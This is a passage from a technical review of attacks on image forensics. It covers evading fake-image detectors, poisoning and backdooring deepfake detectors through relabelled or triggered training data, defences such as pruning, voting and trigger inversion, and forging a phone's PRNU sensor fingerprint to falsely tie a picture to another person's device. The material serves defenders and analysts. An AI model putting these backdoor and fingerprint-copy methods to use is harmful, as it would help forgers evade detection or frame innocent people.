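The evidence is weaker when the assessor has a single image and no original. The assessor can re-save or slightly shrink the image and see how the score changes. Processing usually makes unattacked fakes harder to detect, but it can damage a perturbation. Medium processing, for example, raised the AUC under the ensemble attack from 0.14 to 0.43. A score that moves sharply towards "fake" after light processing is therefore a reason to look closer, but it isn't proof of an attack, because heavy processing also raised UnivFD's AUC on unattacked Chameleon images from 0.79 to 0.85. A stable score doesn't rule out an attack either, since medium processing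 barely weakened the Diverse Input attack.

Disagreement between detectors is also ambiguous, because either an attack or an unfamiliar generator can cause it. Corvi had an AUC of 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and 0.52 on Stable Diffusion 2 images, while UnivFD had at least 0.92 on both.

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that its DINOv2-based detector copes well with moderate blur, JPEG qualities from 95 down to 65, and resizing to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original size. If such a detector suddenly fails on images within those ranges, ordinary processing is a less likely cause. These results do not show how the detector would respond to a deliberate perturbation.

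In some cases the image alone can't show whether someone was trying to evade detection. A forger who shrinks and re-saves a fake to hide its traces produces the same file as an ordinary user who shrinks and re-saves it to send to a friend. Restoring the background of a repainted photograph likewise produces the same file whatever the motive. When the attacker has adjusted the generator itself, no unperturbed original exists for comparison. Heavy compression by a platform can also erase most signs of a perturbation. In these cases the assessor needs evidence from outside the image, such as the file from before upload or logs of one account submitting many slightly different versions of a picture.

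## Poisoning the training data with relabelled or altered samples

An attacker needs access to a detector's training data to poison it, and forensic developers often collect and label data in ways that give attackers several opportunities. Many developers train on collections that somebody else assembled, such as the face sets FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. Others gather images from social media users, and Cao and Gong (2021) point out in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* that an attacker can pose as an ordinary user to contribute poisoned images. Developers may also pay outside annotators, who can change labels but not pictures.

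Web scraping is risky because whoever controls a web address controls the image that a scraper finds there. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains listed in it. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) examines a less direct attack, which poisons an image generator whose output a developer then uses to help train a classifier. Its experiments use ordinary image classifiers, but forensic developers also use other people's generators to make their fake images. A trigger hidden in a generator's output would then appear on images labelled "fake", and the detector might learn to flag any real photograph that carried it.

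Some attackers try to reduce the detector's accuracy on all images, which an operator should notice in routine testing. Others plant a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged.

### Why random relabelling does little

The simplest poisoning attack changes labels and leaves the images alone. Let p be the true probability that an image with certain traces is fake. Suppose that the attacker relabels a share a of the fakes as real and a share b of the real images as fake, choosing them at random. Among the training images with those traces, the share labelled "fake" is then

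(1 − a)·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)·p

An ideal learner, with enough data to learn this share exactly, calls an image fake when the share exceeds 1/2. As long as a + b is less than 1, that happens when

p > (1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b)

Without poisoning, the threshold is 1/2. If a and b are equal and below 1/2, the numerator is half the denominator, so the threshold stays at 1/2 and the ideal learner makes the same classifications as before.

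For example, if 700 of 1,000 training images with the same doubtful traces are fake, relabelling a quarter of each kind turns 175 fakes into "real" and 75 real images into "fake". That leaves 600 images labelled "fake", so the majority label is still correct.

Cao and Gong tested label flipping on an Xception-based detector, which they trained on about 933,000 faces from FaceForensics++ and Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Its accuracy without poisoning was 0.96. Accuracy fell by 0.04 when they flipped the labels of about 25% of the training faces, from real to fake and from fake to real, and by 0.07 when they flipped 37.5%.

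An ideal learner with unlimited data would have lost nothing. With 37.5% of the labels wrong, the gap between the two labels in any group of similar images shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a real learner needs roughly 16 times as many examples to identify the majority label as reliably. Cao and Gong suspect that redundancy in their large training set protected the detector. If they are right, a detector trained on a few thousand images would probably lose more performance from the same share of wrong labels.

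When Cao and Gong flipped half of the labels, the detector classified every test image as real. At that flip rate a + b = 1, so the labels contain no information. They suggest that the detector settled on "real" because the training set had slightly more real faces than fakes. However, flipping half of the labels at random leaves the two labels about equally common, so this result may have been due to chance during training.

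Random relabelling can still cause problems for an operator who uses a fixed threshold, because it narrows the range of scores. If 37.5% of the labels in each class are flipped (a = b = 0.375), an ideal learner's scores all lie between 0.375 and 0.625, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag nothing. The ranking of the images doesn't change, so an operator who sets the threshold from a trusted sample of real images would get the same results as without the relabelling.

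### When relabelling does more harm

Relabelling only the fakes or only the real images moves the threshold. If the attacker relabels 40% of the fakes as real, the ideal learner calls an image fake only when p exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. In the example above, 420 of the 1,000 doubtful images would then be labelled fake, so the verdict on the whole group would change to real. If the attacker instead relabels 40% of the real images as fake, the threshold drops to about 0.17 and the detector raises more false alarms.

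Only images that score between the old and new thresholds get a different verdict. A detector that separates real images from fakes cleanly loses little accuracy, and most of the new errors are on doubtful images, such as fakes that a platform has compressed heavily. In the ideal case, the ranking of images is again unchanged, so the operator could correct the threshold with a trusted sample of real images. However, once the attacker relabels half of the fakes, the threshold reaches 1 and the ideal learner calls nothing fake.

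An attacker can also poison the sample used to set the detector's threshold, which is much smaller than the training set. Suppose an operator allows 5% false alarms on 1,000 photographs believed to be real, and an attacker has slipped 80 fakes among them. The operator will set the threshold so that the detector flags only 50 of the 1,000 images, so at least 30 of the 80 fakes must pass. If other fakes score like these, the true positive rate can't exceed 62.5%. Adding 80 fakes to this sample can therefore do more harm than relabelling a quarter of 933,000 training faces.

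The derivation also assumes that the attacker relabels images at random. An annotator can instead relabel only images that share some feature, and the effect then depends on the share of wrong labels within that group. If the feature appears in 1% of the fakes and the annotator labels them all real, the overall share of wrong labels is tiny, but an ideal learner will classify every fake with the feature as real.

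In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a backdoor that changes no training pixels. They trained a generative network to find a feature that occurs naturally in the training images, is easy to recognise and is unrelated to the correct label, such as a particular background colour. The annotator relabels the images that show the feature most strongly. At test time, the same network adds the feature to any image the attacker wants misclassified.

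Across six sets of ordinary images, such as digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, relabelling 0.5% of the data gave an average attack success rate of 92.1% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points. An earlier method needed to relabel 10% to succeed 50.9% of the time, and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Xu and colleagues did not test forensic detectors, where the feature would have to be independent of whether an image is fake. Their result is still a good reason not to conclude from Cao and Gong's experiment that wrong labels in general are harmless.

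### Backdoors with false labels

Attackers who can also alter images can add a feature instead of looking for a suitable one. Cao and Gong put a small chessboard pattern, covering 0.1% of the image area, in the bottom right corner of 5% of their training faces and labelled them all "real". About half were real already, so only about 2.5% of the labels changed. Because the pattern appears only on images labelled "real", a detector trained on this data is likely to learn to classify faces with the pattern as real.

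When fakes carried the trigger, the detector's true positive rate fell to 0. The same pattern had no effect on a detector trained without poisoned data, so the poisoned data must have caused the failure. Cao and Gong put the trigger on every test face, so they measured the backdoor but not how the poisoned detector performed on ordinary faces. Later studies measured performance both with and without the trigger.

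In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) used features of the face itself as the trigger instead of a chessboard in the corner, which is easy to spot. They generated faces with StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, gave them an unusual trait such as a very broad smile, a very young appearance or a rough skin texture, and labelled them "real". They chose traits that are rare in the training set because the detector can more easily tell them apart from normal variation.

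Labelling generated faces as real would also have taught the detector that all faces from that generator are real, which its developer might notice. Han, Yang and colleagues therefore added faces made from the same random inputs but without the trait, correctly labelled "fake". With a poisoning rate below 3%, more than 99% of the faces with the trait passed as real, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.2%. The attacker needs only a way to contribute new images, without access to the detector or the original training data.

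A natural trigger might also be activated by accident. If the detector has learned to associate a very broad smile with real images, it may pass a fake with that smile made by someone who doesn't know about the backdoor. That would help other forgers, but it would also give the operator a pattern of missed fakes to investigate.

### Backdoors with correct labels

A clean-label attacker adds the trigger to real images and leaves their labels unchanged. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) showed that this works on handwritten digits and traffic signs. They argued that a developer can find false labels by inspecting the data, since a picture of a 7 labelled "3" is plainly wrong.

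One argument for clean-label poisoning is that a reviewer would notice mislabelled samples. This argument is weaker in forensics, because a good fake looks like a photograph and a reviewer has no reason to question a "real" label on it. Clean-label poisoning still matters where the attacker has no control over labels, for example when a developer collects photographs from a trusted-looking website and labels them all "real".

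Attacks that keep the correct labels need a larger share of poisoned images. Barni and colleagues had to alter at least about 20% of the target class, whereas attacks with false labels had succeeded with 1–4%. A real photograph already contains plenty of evidence that it is real, so the detector can classify it correctly without learning the trigger, whereas only the trigger can explain a false label.

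Percentages like these are hard to compare between tasks. In the digit experiment, which has ten classes, 20% of one class is about 2% of the training set, but in a real-versus-fake task with equal numbers of each, it is 10%.

#### Making a weak trigger count

In *Real is not True*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) present Bad-Deepfake, an attack that exploits weaknesses the detector has even without poisoning. They optimised one faint pattern, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, against an ordinary pre-trained detector so that adding it to a face pushes the score towards "real". Poisoned images that a model keeps learning and forgetting during training contribute more to a backdoor than those it learns once, so the team chose which images to poison by repeatedly training a model and replacing the less useful images.

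The attack poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the FaceForensics++ training images when the labels were false, and 5% to 20% when they were correct. Its success rate reached 100%, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of an unpoisoned detector. With false labels, choosing the images carefully raised the success rate by about 2 to 5 points over choosing them at random.

Their experiments did not include a poisoning rate of zero. The pattern is itself an evasion attack, so it may fool some unpoisoned detectors, and the published results do not separate this effect from that of the poisoning. Cao and Gong's chessboard is a much cruder attack but clearer evidence of a backdoor, because it had no effect on an unpoisoned detector.

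#### Detectors that make their own fakes

Some face forgery detectors use no fakes from the training set. Instead, they learn to recognise the signs of blending in images made from two real faces or two altered versions of the same real face. This causes a problem for a clean-label attacker, because a trigger on a real face also appears in the blended fake made from it, so the detector is trained on the same pattern with both labels.

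Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, got round this by using the fact that blending shifts one face slightly against the other. They looked for a pattern δ that changes as much as possible when it moves by a few pixels:

maximise the average of ‖T(δ) − δ‖₁ over small shifts T

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels. A small shift barely changes a smooth pattern but greatly changes a finely alternating one. With a finely alternating pattern, the trigger on the real face no longer matches its shifted copy in the blended fake, so the detector can link the original pattern to "real". The pattern is faint and covers only the parts of the face that blending affects.

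They added the trigger to real faces from 10% of the training videos and measured the effect with BD-AUC, the probability that the detector scores an ordinary fake as more likely to be fake than one with the trigger. A value of 50% means that the trigger has no effect, and 100% means that fakes with the trigger always score lower than ordinary ones.

Against Xception, which learns from ready-made fakes, the attack reached 99.7%, but so did some older and simpler methods. Against SBI and Face X-ray, which generate their own fakes for training, it reached 84.5% and 79.8%, compared with 68.1% and 72.1% for the best older method. A detector's training method therefore affects how easy it is to poison. AUC on ordinary images changed by about one point or less.

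BD-AUC shows that the trigger lowers the scores of fakes, but not how many fall below the operator's threshold. For SBI, the trigger reduced the average score of fakes from 55.8 to 16.0 out of 100. With a threshold of 50, most triggered fakes would probably pass as real, but the exact share is unknown.

Detectors differ even more in the neighbouring field of face anti-spoofing, where systems check whether a camera sees a live person or a printed photograph or screen. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, hid the facial features of one chosen spoof image inside pictures of live faces. The backdoor worked almost every time against some systems, but only at injection rates of 50% or more. In one test, an injection rate of 80% gave a success rate of 43%. Few attackers could corrupt that much of a training set without controlling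 all of it.

#### A trigger with a password

In *Where the Devil Hides* (CVPR 2025), Yuan, Dong and Li considered a dataset provider who poisons the data and sells access to the backdoor. They trained a network that takes a face and a passcode and produces a faint pattern, different for each face. Only patterns made with the right passcode should activate the backdoor, so someone who obtains the network but not the passcode can't trigger it.

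To teach the detector this distinction, they also added patterns made with other passcodes to many training faces and kept the correct labels on those faces. These decoys keep the detector from treating all of the network's patterns as the trigger, so it has to learn the one passcode.

In the clean-label version, a detector can learn from the evidence already in the image instead of the pattern. To counter this, Yuan and colleagues trained the network to make a helper detector give the wrong answer. A real face with the pattern then looks somewhat fake but is still labelled "real", which leaves the pattern as the best explanation for the label. This step raised the attack's success rate from about 84–87% of images to 96–98% across four detectors.

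In tests of eight detectors on FaceForensics++ at a nominal poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 98.8–100% of the time with false labels and 90.1–97.7% with correct ones. Poisoning changed ordinary accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and some poisoned detectors scored slightly better than clean ones. Patterns made with a wrong passcode succeeded at most 2.2% of the time with false labels and 8.5% with correct ones.

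Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of one class, which is 5% of the training set. They also put decoy patterns on half of the images in one class, another 25% of the set, so the attacker altered about 30% of the images. That is realistic for an attacker who supplies the whole dataset, as the paper's threat model assumes, but not for one who posts pictures and hopes that a scraper finds them.

The backdoor also had high success rates when detectors trained on FaceForensics++ were tested on other face collections. But before poisoning, those detectors were only 48–62% accurate on the other collections, which is close to guessing, so these success rates are weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

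### Which error each test measured

Yuan et al.'s false-label and clean-label attacks cause opposite errors. In the false-label test, they put the trigger on real faces and labelled them "fake", so the attack succeeds when the detector flags a real face. This would suit someone who wants to discredit genuine pictures. In the clean-label test, they put the trigger on real faces labelled "real", so the attack succeeds when a fake passes. Their diagram shows the trigger on fake faces in both attacks, which would reverse the two errors, but they state explicitly that in the experiments they put it on real faces.

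The difference between 99% and 94% therefore doesn't show how much easier false labels make evasion, because only the clean-label test measured evasion. The clean-label figures are the relevant ones for an operator who worries mainly about missed fakes.

| Study | Poisoned share of training data | Labels | Error counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gong | 5% | False | Fakes with the trigger called real | True positive rate of 0 |
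| Han, Yang and colleagues | Under 3% | False | Fakes with the trait called real | Over 99% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5–2% | False | Fakes with the trigger called real | Up to 100% across both versions |
| Sun and colleagues | 5–20% | Correct | Fakes with the trigger called real | Up to 100% across both versions |
| Liang and colleagues | Real faces from 10% of videos | Correct | Lower scores for fakes with the trigger | BD-AUC of 79.8–99.7% |
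| Yuan and colleagues | 5%, plus 25% decoys | False | Real faces with the trigger called fake | 98.8–100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5%, plus 25% decoys | Correct | Fakes with the trigger called real | 90.1–97.7% |

All of these experiments used faces, and most used FaceForensics++, whose images come from about 1,000 original videos. None tested the newer kind of detector, which adds a small classifier to a frozen foundation model. Poisoned data can change only the classifier in such a detector, so a trigger works only if the frozen model responds to it, and some faint triggers may fail. But the foundation model was usually trained on web images, so the developer has to trust that data as well.

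### Trying to remove a backdoor

Yuan and Liang each tested four standard ways of repairing a poisoned detector:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training on a small set of clean images, in the hope that the detector forgets the backdoor.
- **Fine-pruning** first deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since the backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes.
- **Distillation** uses a fine-tuned copy of the detector as a teacher and trains the original to imitate it.
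- **Unlearning** looks for the training images that the model learns fastest, which are often the poisoned ones, and trains the model to undo what it learned from them.

The table gives the attack success rate for Yuan's attack and the BD-AUC for Liang's attack on SBI.

| Defence | Yuan, false labels | Yuan, correct labels | Liang, BD-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2% | 98.7% | 83.2% |
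| Fine-pruning | 99.8% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Distillation | 100% | 94.5% | 86.1% |
| Unlearning | 100% | 84.2% | 81.2% |

No defence reduced any of the attacks by more than about 12 points. Fine-tuning is weak here because clean images contain no trigger, so they don't contradict the detector's learned rule that the trigger means "real". Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the defences suit general image classification better than forensics. That is plausible, since forensic traces and faint triggers are the same kind of signal and a detector may well process both with the same neurons.

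Strong blurring nearly cancelled Yuan's attack. On the detector F3Net, the attack's success rate fell quickly as the blur increased and was close to zero at the largest radius. Noise, cropping and compression made much less difference. Yuan's tests did not include downscaling, which also averages neighbouring pixels, so a platform that shrinks its uploads might weaken the trigger unintentionally.

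Yuan and colleagues doubt that anybody would use heavy blur in practice because it spoils the picture, but an operator could blur only the copy that goes to the detector. The harder problem is that blur also removes forensic traces, and even mild blur greatly reduced the true positive rate of Pandey's detectors. Blurring may work better as a check. If a detector rates a face as real before blurring and clearly fake afterwards, the image deserves closer examination, though an ordinary evasion attack could produce the same change.

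### Majority voting

A developer can also train many detectors and take a majority vote. Cao and Gong describe such ensembles as the strongest available defence against backdoors, though with lower accuracy on unpoisoned images. For example, if each detector learns from a separate part of the data, one poisoned image can influence only one vote.

Suppose that 101 detectors, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a fake, and 90 call it fake while 11 call it real. The attacker has to change 40 votes to reverse the result, which is guaranteed to take at least 40 poisoned images in 40 different parts, whatever the trigger looks like.

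Voting protects against a certain number of poisoned images, not a percentage of the training set. Poisoning 5% of Cao and Gong's training set means altering about 47,000 faces, or over 450 in each of the 101 parts if they are spread evenly. Every detector would then train on the same proportion of poisoned images that fooled a single detector. Voting therefore protects against someone who sneaks in a few dozen images, but much less against a dataset supplier. Each detector would also learn from about 9,000 faces instead of 933,000, which explains the loss of accuracy.

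### Finding the poisoned images

People are poor at finding poisoned images by eye. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 volunteers tried to pick the image with a hidden trigger from groups of five. They had been told what triggers typically look like, but they did no better than chance. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels.

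Liang and colleagues asked 74 people whether faces with their trigger showed signs of manipulation. The participants said yes for 37% of the faces, compared with 50–88% for faces with older triggers. All of the faces were already fake, so some of those answers may reflect flaws in the fakes rather than the trigger.

Automatic cleaning usually needs a set of images that the developer knows to be clean, and that set must be very pure. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite results in which five such methods collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Their own method, SAGE, instead uses a handful of images that an expert has verified, some clean and some poisoned. A neural network trained on a separate dataset turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. SAGE then estimates the probability that a training image i is poisoned:

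ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the verified images j. The value gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j, and a larger τ gives more weight to the most similar images. SAGE removes image i if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. For example, with τ = 10, an image with similarity 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.6 and 0.5 to two clean ones gets an estimate of about 0.94.

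Han, Atefi and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, using a verified set of 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. Against attacks that target a single image without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and discarded no more than 2% of the data. Against four clean-label backdoors, it reduced attack success from 90–94% to 13–46%. One competing defence reduced it to 5–10%, but discarded so much data that accuracy fell to about 50%.

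A residual success rate of 46% is high for a forensic detector, since one undetected fake may be enough for an attacker. The method also may not transfer to forensics at all, because its network learned to group pictures by what they show, while real and fake faces show the same thing and differ only in faint traces. A developer would probably have to train a new network that is sensitive to those traces, and would still need an expert to find the first poisoned images.

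### Finding a backdoor in a finished detector

Often the developer has a finished model and no access to its training data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). Teams in the programme used two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, which is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs the pattern that activates the backdoor. It needs more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method.

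Neural Cleanse, a well-known form of trigger inversion, searches for the smallest change that makes a model give all images the same label. If a tiny change is enough for one label, that label probably has a backdoor. Cao and Gong note that the method fails when the trigger works only on some images, such as faces with blonde hair, because no single change then works on all of them.

The search has further problems with forensic detectors. A real-versus-fake detector has only two labels, so there is little to compare a suspicious result with. Yuan's patterns also differ from face to face, whereas the search looks for one pattern that works on every image.

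The most serious difficulty is that some patterns already fool even clean forensic detectors. Carlini and Farid, for example, fooled an unpoisoned detector with a single noise patch. Trigger inversion would probably find a similar pattern in almost any forensic detector, and the analyst could not easily tell whether somebody had planted it. Reese and colleagues found more generally that models often develop exploitable shortcuts on their own, which they call natural trojans.

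According to Reese and colleagues, removing a known backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The repairs tested in the programme reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean. Retraining a suspect model on trusted data is therefore safer than repairing it, provided that the developer knows which data to trust.

### Checking where the data came from

Because inspection and repair are both unreliable, the origin of the data matters a great deal. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, model provenance checks, input filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

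Forensic developers have an advantage because they can generate many of their fakes themselves. Real photographs are harder to secure, and they are what a clean-label attacker needs to alter. The safest source is a set of cameras under the developer's control. For images from elsewhere, the developer can record the supplier and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Comparing hashes later would reveal whether someone swapped an image after its domain expired.

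A hash can't reveal poisoning if the supplier altered the images before delivery, as in Yuan's scenario. A record of who supplied which images is more useful then, because the developer can train a second detector without one supplier's images and compare the two detectors on incoming uploads. Ordinary differences in training will cause some disagreements, but a backdoor should cause many confident ones on images that have little else in common. None of the studies above tested this check, and it requires a full training run for each supplier.

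### Has anyone poisoned a deployed detector?

None of these studies reports that anyone poisoned a forensic detector in use. In every experiment, the researchers poisoned the data and trained the detector themselves. The web-domain research showed only what an attacker could have done.

The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance. A good backdoor doesn't change the results of the accuracy tests that operators run, and a fake that passes because of a trigger looks like any other miss. To have a chance of telling the two apart, an operator would need to keep the missed fakes, the training images and the record of their sources.

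## Making an image carry another camera's trace

In the impersonation example from the second section, someone takes an incriminating picture with their own phone and wants an analyst to conclude that a colleague's phone took it. The forger can copy the sensor pattern (PRNU) of the colleague's phone, which identifies a single device. They can also imitate the processing traces shared by all phones of that model, which learned detectors usually look for. Copying PRNU is the older attack, and researchers have studied the defences against it in more detail.

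### How a photograph points to one camera

PRNU acts as a multiplier on the light that reaches each pixel. The sensor fingerprint K has one small number per pixel. If K is 0.01 at some pixel, that pixel reads 1% high. This adds 2 grey levels where the scene brightness is 200, but only 0.2 where it is 20, so dark areas carry little of the fingerprint.

To estimate K, an analyst takes N photographs from the camera and runs a denoising filter F on each. The part that the filter removes is the noise residual, W = I − F(I), where I is the photograph. It contains the fingerprint, random noise and some scene detail that the filter treated as noise. The analyst then combines the residuals, pixel by pixel:

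K̂ = (W₁I₁ + … + W_N·I_N) / (I₁² + … + I_N²)

Averaging many pictures from the same camera mostly cancels out noise and scene detail, which differ from picture to picture, while the camera's fingerprint stays the same. Pictures of a clear sky or a white wall work best because they contain little detail.

To test a questioned photograph J, the analyst compares its residual with J·K̂, the pattern the camera should have left in that scene. The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), which is the squared correlation between the two patterns when aligned, divided by the average squared correlation when one is shifted against the other. Analysts usually accept a match when the PCE is above 60. At that threshold, the aligned correlation is nearly eight times its typical size at other shifts.

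That threshold comes from Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009), in *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, who wanted to help investigators use the method in court. According to *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, they tested over a million images from 6,896 cameras and found a false match rate of 10⁻⁵ and a detection rate of 97.6%. At that false match rate, comparing one photograph with the fingerprints of 100,000 unrelated cameras would produce about one false match.

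### Copying the fingerprint

The forger can estimate a fingerprint in the same way as the analyst, using photographs that the colleague has posted online. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, describe how the forger then plants the estimate K̂ in a picture J from another camera:

J′ = J(1 + αK̂)

The result J′ is rounded to whole pixel values, and α is the strength of the planted fingerprint. Multiplying by J makes the pattern stronger in bright areas, as it is in images from a real sensor. In their experiments, the forged pictures differed from the originals by a root mean square of only 0.6 to 0.7 grey levels, too little for anyone to see.

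If α is too small, the score stays below the analyst's threshold. In the example above, a strength of 0.1 would add 0.2 grey levels to a pixel of brightness 200, and rounding would remove it. If α is too large, the match is stronger than the colleague's phone would produce for such a scene, which an analyst who has the phone can check by photographing similar scenes. The forger doesn't know the true fingerprint, so finding a natural strength is hard. Goljan and colleagues let their simulated forger tune α against another image of similar content from the victim's camera.

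An analyst may also detect the forgery from JPEG step sizes or a demosaicing pattern that don't match the colleague's phone, unless the forger used a phone of the same model. The picture still contains the fingerprint of the forger's own sensor, but an analyst can't look for it without other images from the forger's phone.

### Leftovers from the stolen photographs

The forger's estimate is an average, so it contains a little of the residual of every photograph that went into it, including scene detail and random noise. Planting the estimate transfers these leftovers to the forged picture. Goljan and colleagues' triangle test uses them to help the victim identify the photographs the forger used.

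The victim first makes a clean fingerprint from new photographs that the forger can't have. For each old photograph, the test then measures three correlations: between the photograph and the clean fingerprint, between the questioned picture and the clean fingerprint, and between the photograph and the questioned picture. The first two predict how large the third should be if the two pictures share only the sensor pattern. In simplified form, the prediction is

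predicted correlation = (photograph with fingerprint) × (questioned picture with fingerprint) × μ / q²

where μ corrects for how the two scenes weaken the pattern and q is the quality of the clean fingerprint. If the first two correlations are 0.2 and 0.1 and the correction is 1, the prediction is 0.02. A measured value of 0.03 would be suspicious if innocent photographs normally stay much closer to their predictions.

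Goljan and colleagues tried this test on six forged pictures, using 669 photographs the forger had not used to find the normal spread. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the test identified every stolen photograph when the forger had used 20. Depending on the picture, it identified 60–100% of them when the forger had used 50, and 20–76% when the forger had used 100. The rate falls because each photograph leaves a weaker trace in the forgery when the forger averages more of them.

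The victim can recover some of this loss by pooling the results. For one forgery made from 100 photographs, the test identified 48% of them when it checked each one separately. When the victim tested 40 photographs together, about half of them stolen, the test exposed the forgery 99% of the time. The test also works without the stolen photographs if the forger has made two pictures with the same estimate, since both contain the same leftovers. Planting several pictures to make the accusation more convincing therefore increases the forger's risk of exposure.

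#### A copy that leaves less behind

Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, weakened the triangle test by scattering the traces that individual stolen photographs leave in the forgery. Their attack divides the picture into small blocks and estimates the fingerprint for each block from a different random subset of the stolen photographs. Each photograph then contributes to only a small part of the forgery, but the fingerprint is still present everywhere. The attack also sets the fingerprint's strength from the amount of visible change, so the forger doesn't need the true fingerprint.

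The attack was tested on 2,900 images from four cameras. At the stronger of two settings, camera identification accepted at least 97% of the forgeries, whichever method the forger used. The table shows how often the triangle test succeeded, averaged over the three cameras that supplied the forger's pictures.

| Stolen photographs | Identified, simple copy | Identified, improved copy | Second forgery detected, simple copy | Second forgery detected, improved copy |
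|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| 50 | 95% | 79% | 99% | 87% |
| 100 | 88% | 46% | 99% | 70% |
| 200 | 73% | 14% | 99% | 55% |
| 300 | 61% | 6% | 99% | 47% |

The improvement helps a forger with 300 photographs a great deal, but makes little difference to one with 20. Even if the test flags only 6% of the stolen photographs, that may help the victim. It would flag about 18 of 300 stolen photographs, but at a false alarm rate of 0.1% it would flag fewer than one of 300 innocent photographs on average. The pooled test uses this kind of evidence, and the improved attack reduced its success by only 10 to 30 points on average, though the victim still needs to have kept the photographs.

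### Keeping part of the fingerprint private

The triangle test can only expose a forgery that already exists. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) examines an earlier defence by Quiring and Kirchner that withholds part of the fingerprint from the forger. JPEG compression often rounds the finest patterns in each 8-by-8 block to zero, so a forger who works from public photographs, which are usually JPEGs, gets a poor estimate of the finest part of the fingerprint. The camera's owner can estimate the whole fingerprint from uncompressed pictures that they have never shared.

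The owner's test uses only this fine part, called the fragile fingerprint. In tests on uncompressed images, 28 of the 64 patterns in each block identified cameras as reliably as all 64.

How much the forger can learn depends on the quality of the public JPEGs. Quiring and colleagues gathered more than 1.4 million images from Twitter, Instagram, Imgur, DeviantArt and Flickr, and found an average JPEG quality of 83.5. They gave a simulated forger 4,648 photographs from one camera. The copy attack succeeded at quality 100, but at quality 85 it failed at every strength when the owner relied on only the 15 finest patterns.

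At quality 90, with 28 patterns, a strong enough copy could still pass. But a stronger copy also leaves more traces of the stolen photographs in the forgery, and at the strength where forgeries began to pass, the triangle test identified more than half of those photographs. Quiring and colleagues used the original copy attack in this comparison, so a forger using the 2017 improvement might pass both tests more easily.

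The defence is less widely useful than its results suggest, because it works only when the questioned picture is uncompressed. A genuine JPEG from the colleague's phone also lacks the fragile fingerprint, so its absence from a forged JPEG is not evidence of forgery. The colleague could use the defence to disown a forged raw file, but not a forged JPEG, which is the format people usually share.

### Phones that match without any copying

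All of these tests assume that a match points to one device, but modern phones of one model can share patterns stronger than the PRNU. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* found the same diagonal pattern in the versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ sold outside the United States. Most pictures from any of them scored above 60 against the fingerprint of one S10. A forger with one of these phones could take an ordinary picture that matches a colleague's phone of the same kind, without stealing any of the colleague's photographs.

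Raw photographs skip the processing that adds the pattern. A fingerprint of the S10 estimated from raw files produced no false matches at the threshold of 60 and still recognised 94% of the phone's own pictures. Estimating it this way requires access to the phone, and the cheaper Galaxy A5 series, including the A56 from 2025, has the problem but can't save raw files.

Loison et al. found that a fixed threshold of 60 could not separate true from false matches on the 2025 phones they tested. They measured performance at a 5% false match rate, which they consider too high for real casework. Their data contained 1,920 false pairings, far too few to check a rate near 10⁻⁵. Their correction for shared patterns, described in the first section, would probably not stop a copy attack. It removes what phones of the same model have in common, but a forger who copies from the colleague's photographs also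 copies what is particular to that phone.

Generated images can also match a phone's fingerprint by accident. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 150 images from two generators with the fingerprints of 22 phones from a 2021 collection. At the usual threshold, every ChatGPT 5 image matched every phone, and the false match rate for Adobe's Firefly Image 4 was 61%. Klier and Baier warn that someone could generate criminal images to accuse another person, and that the standard procedure might then tie the images to that person's phone.

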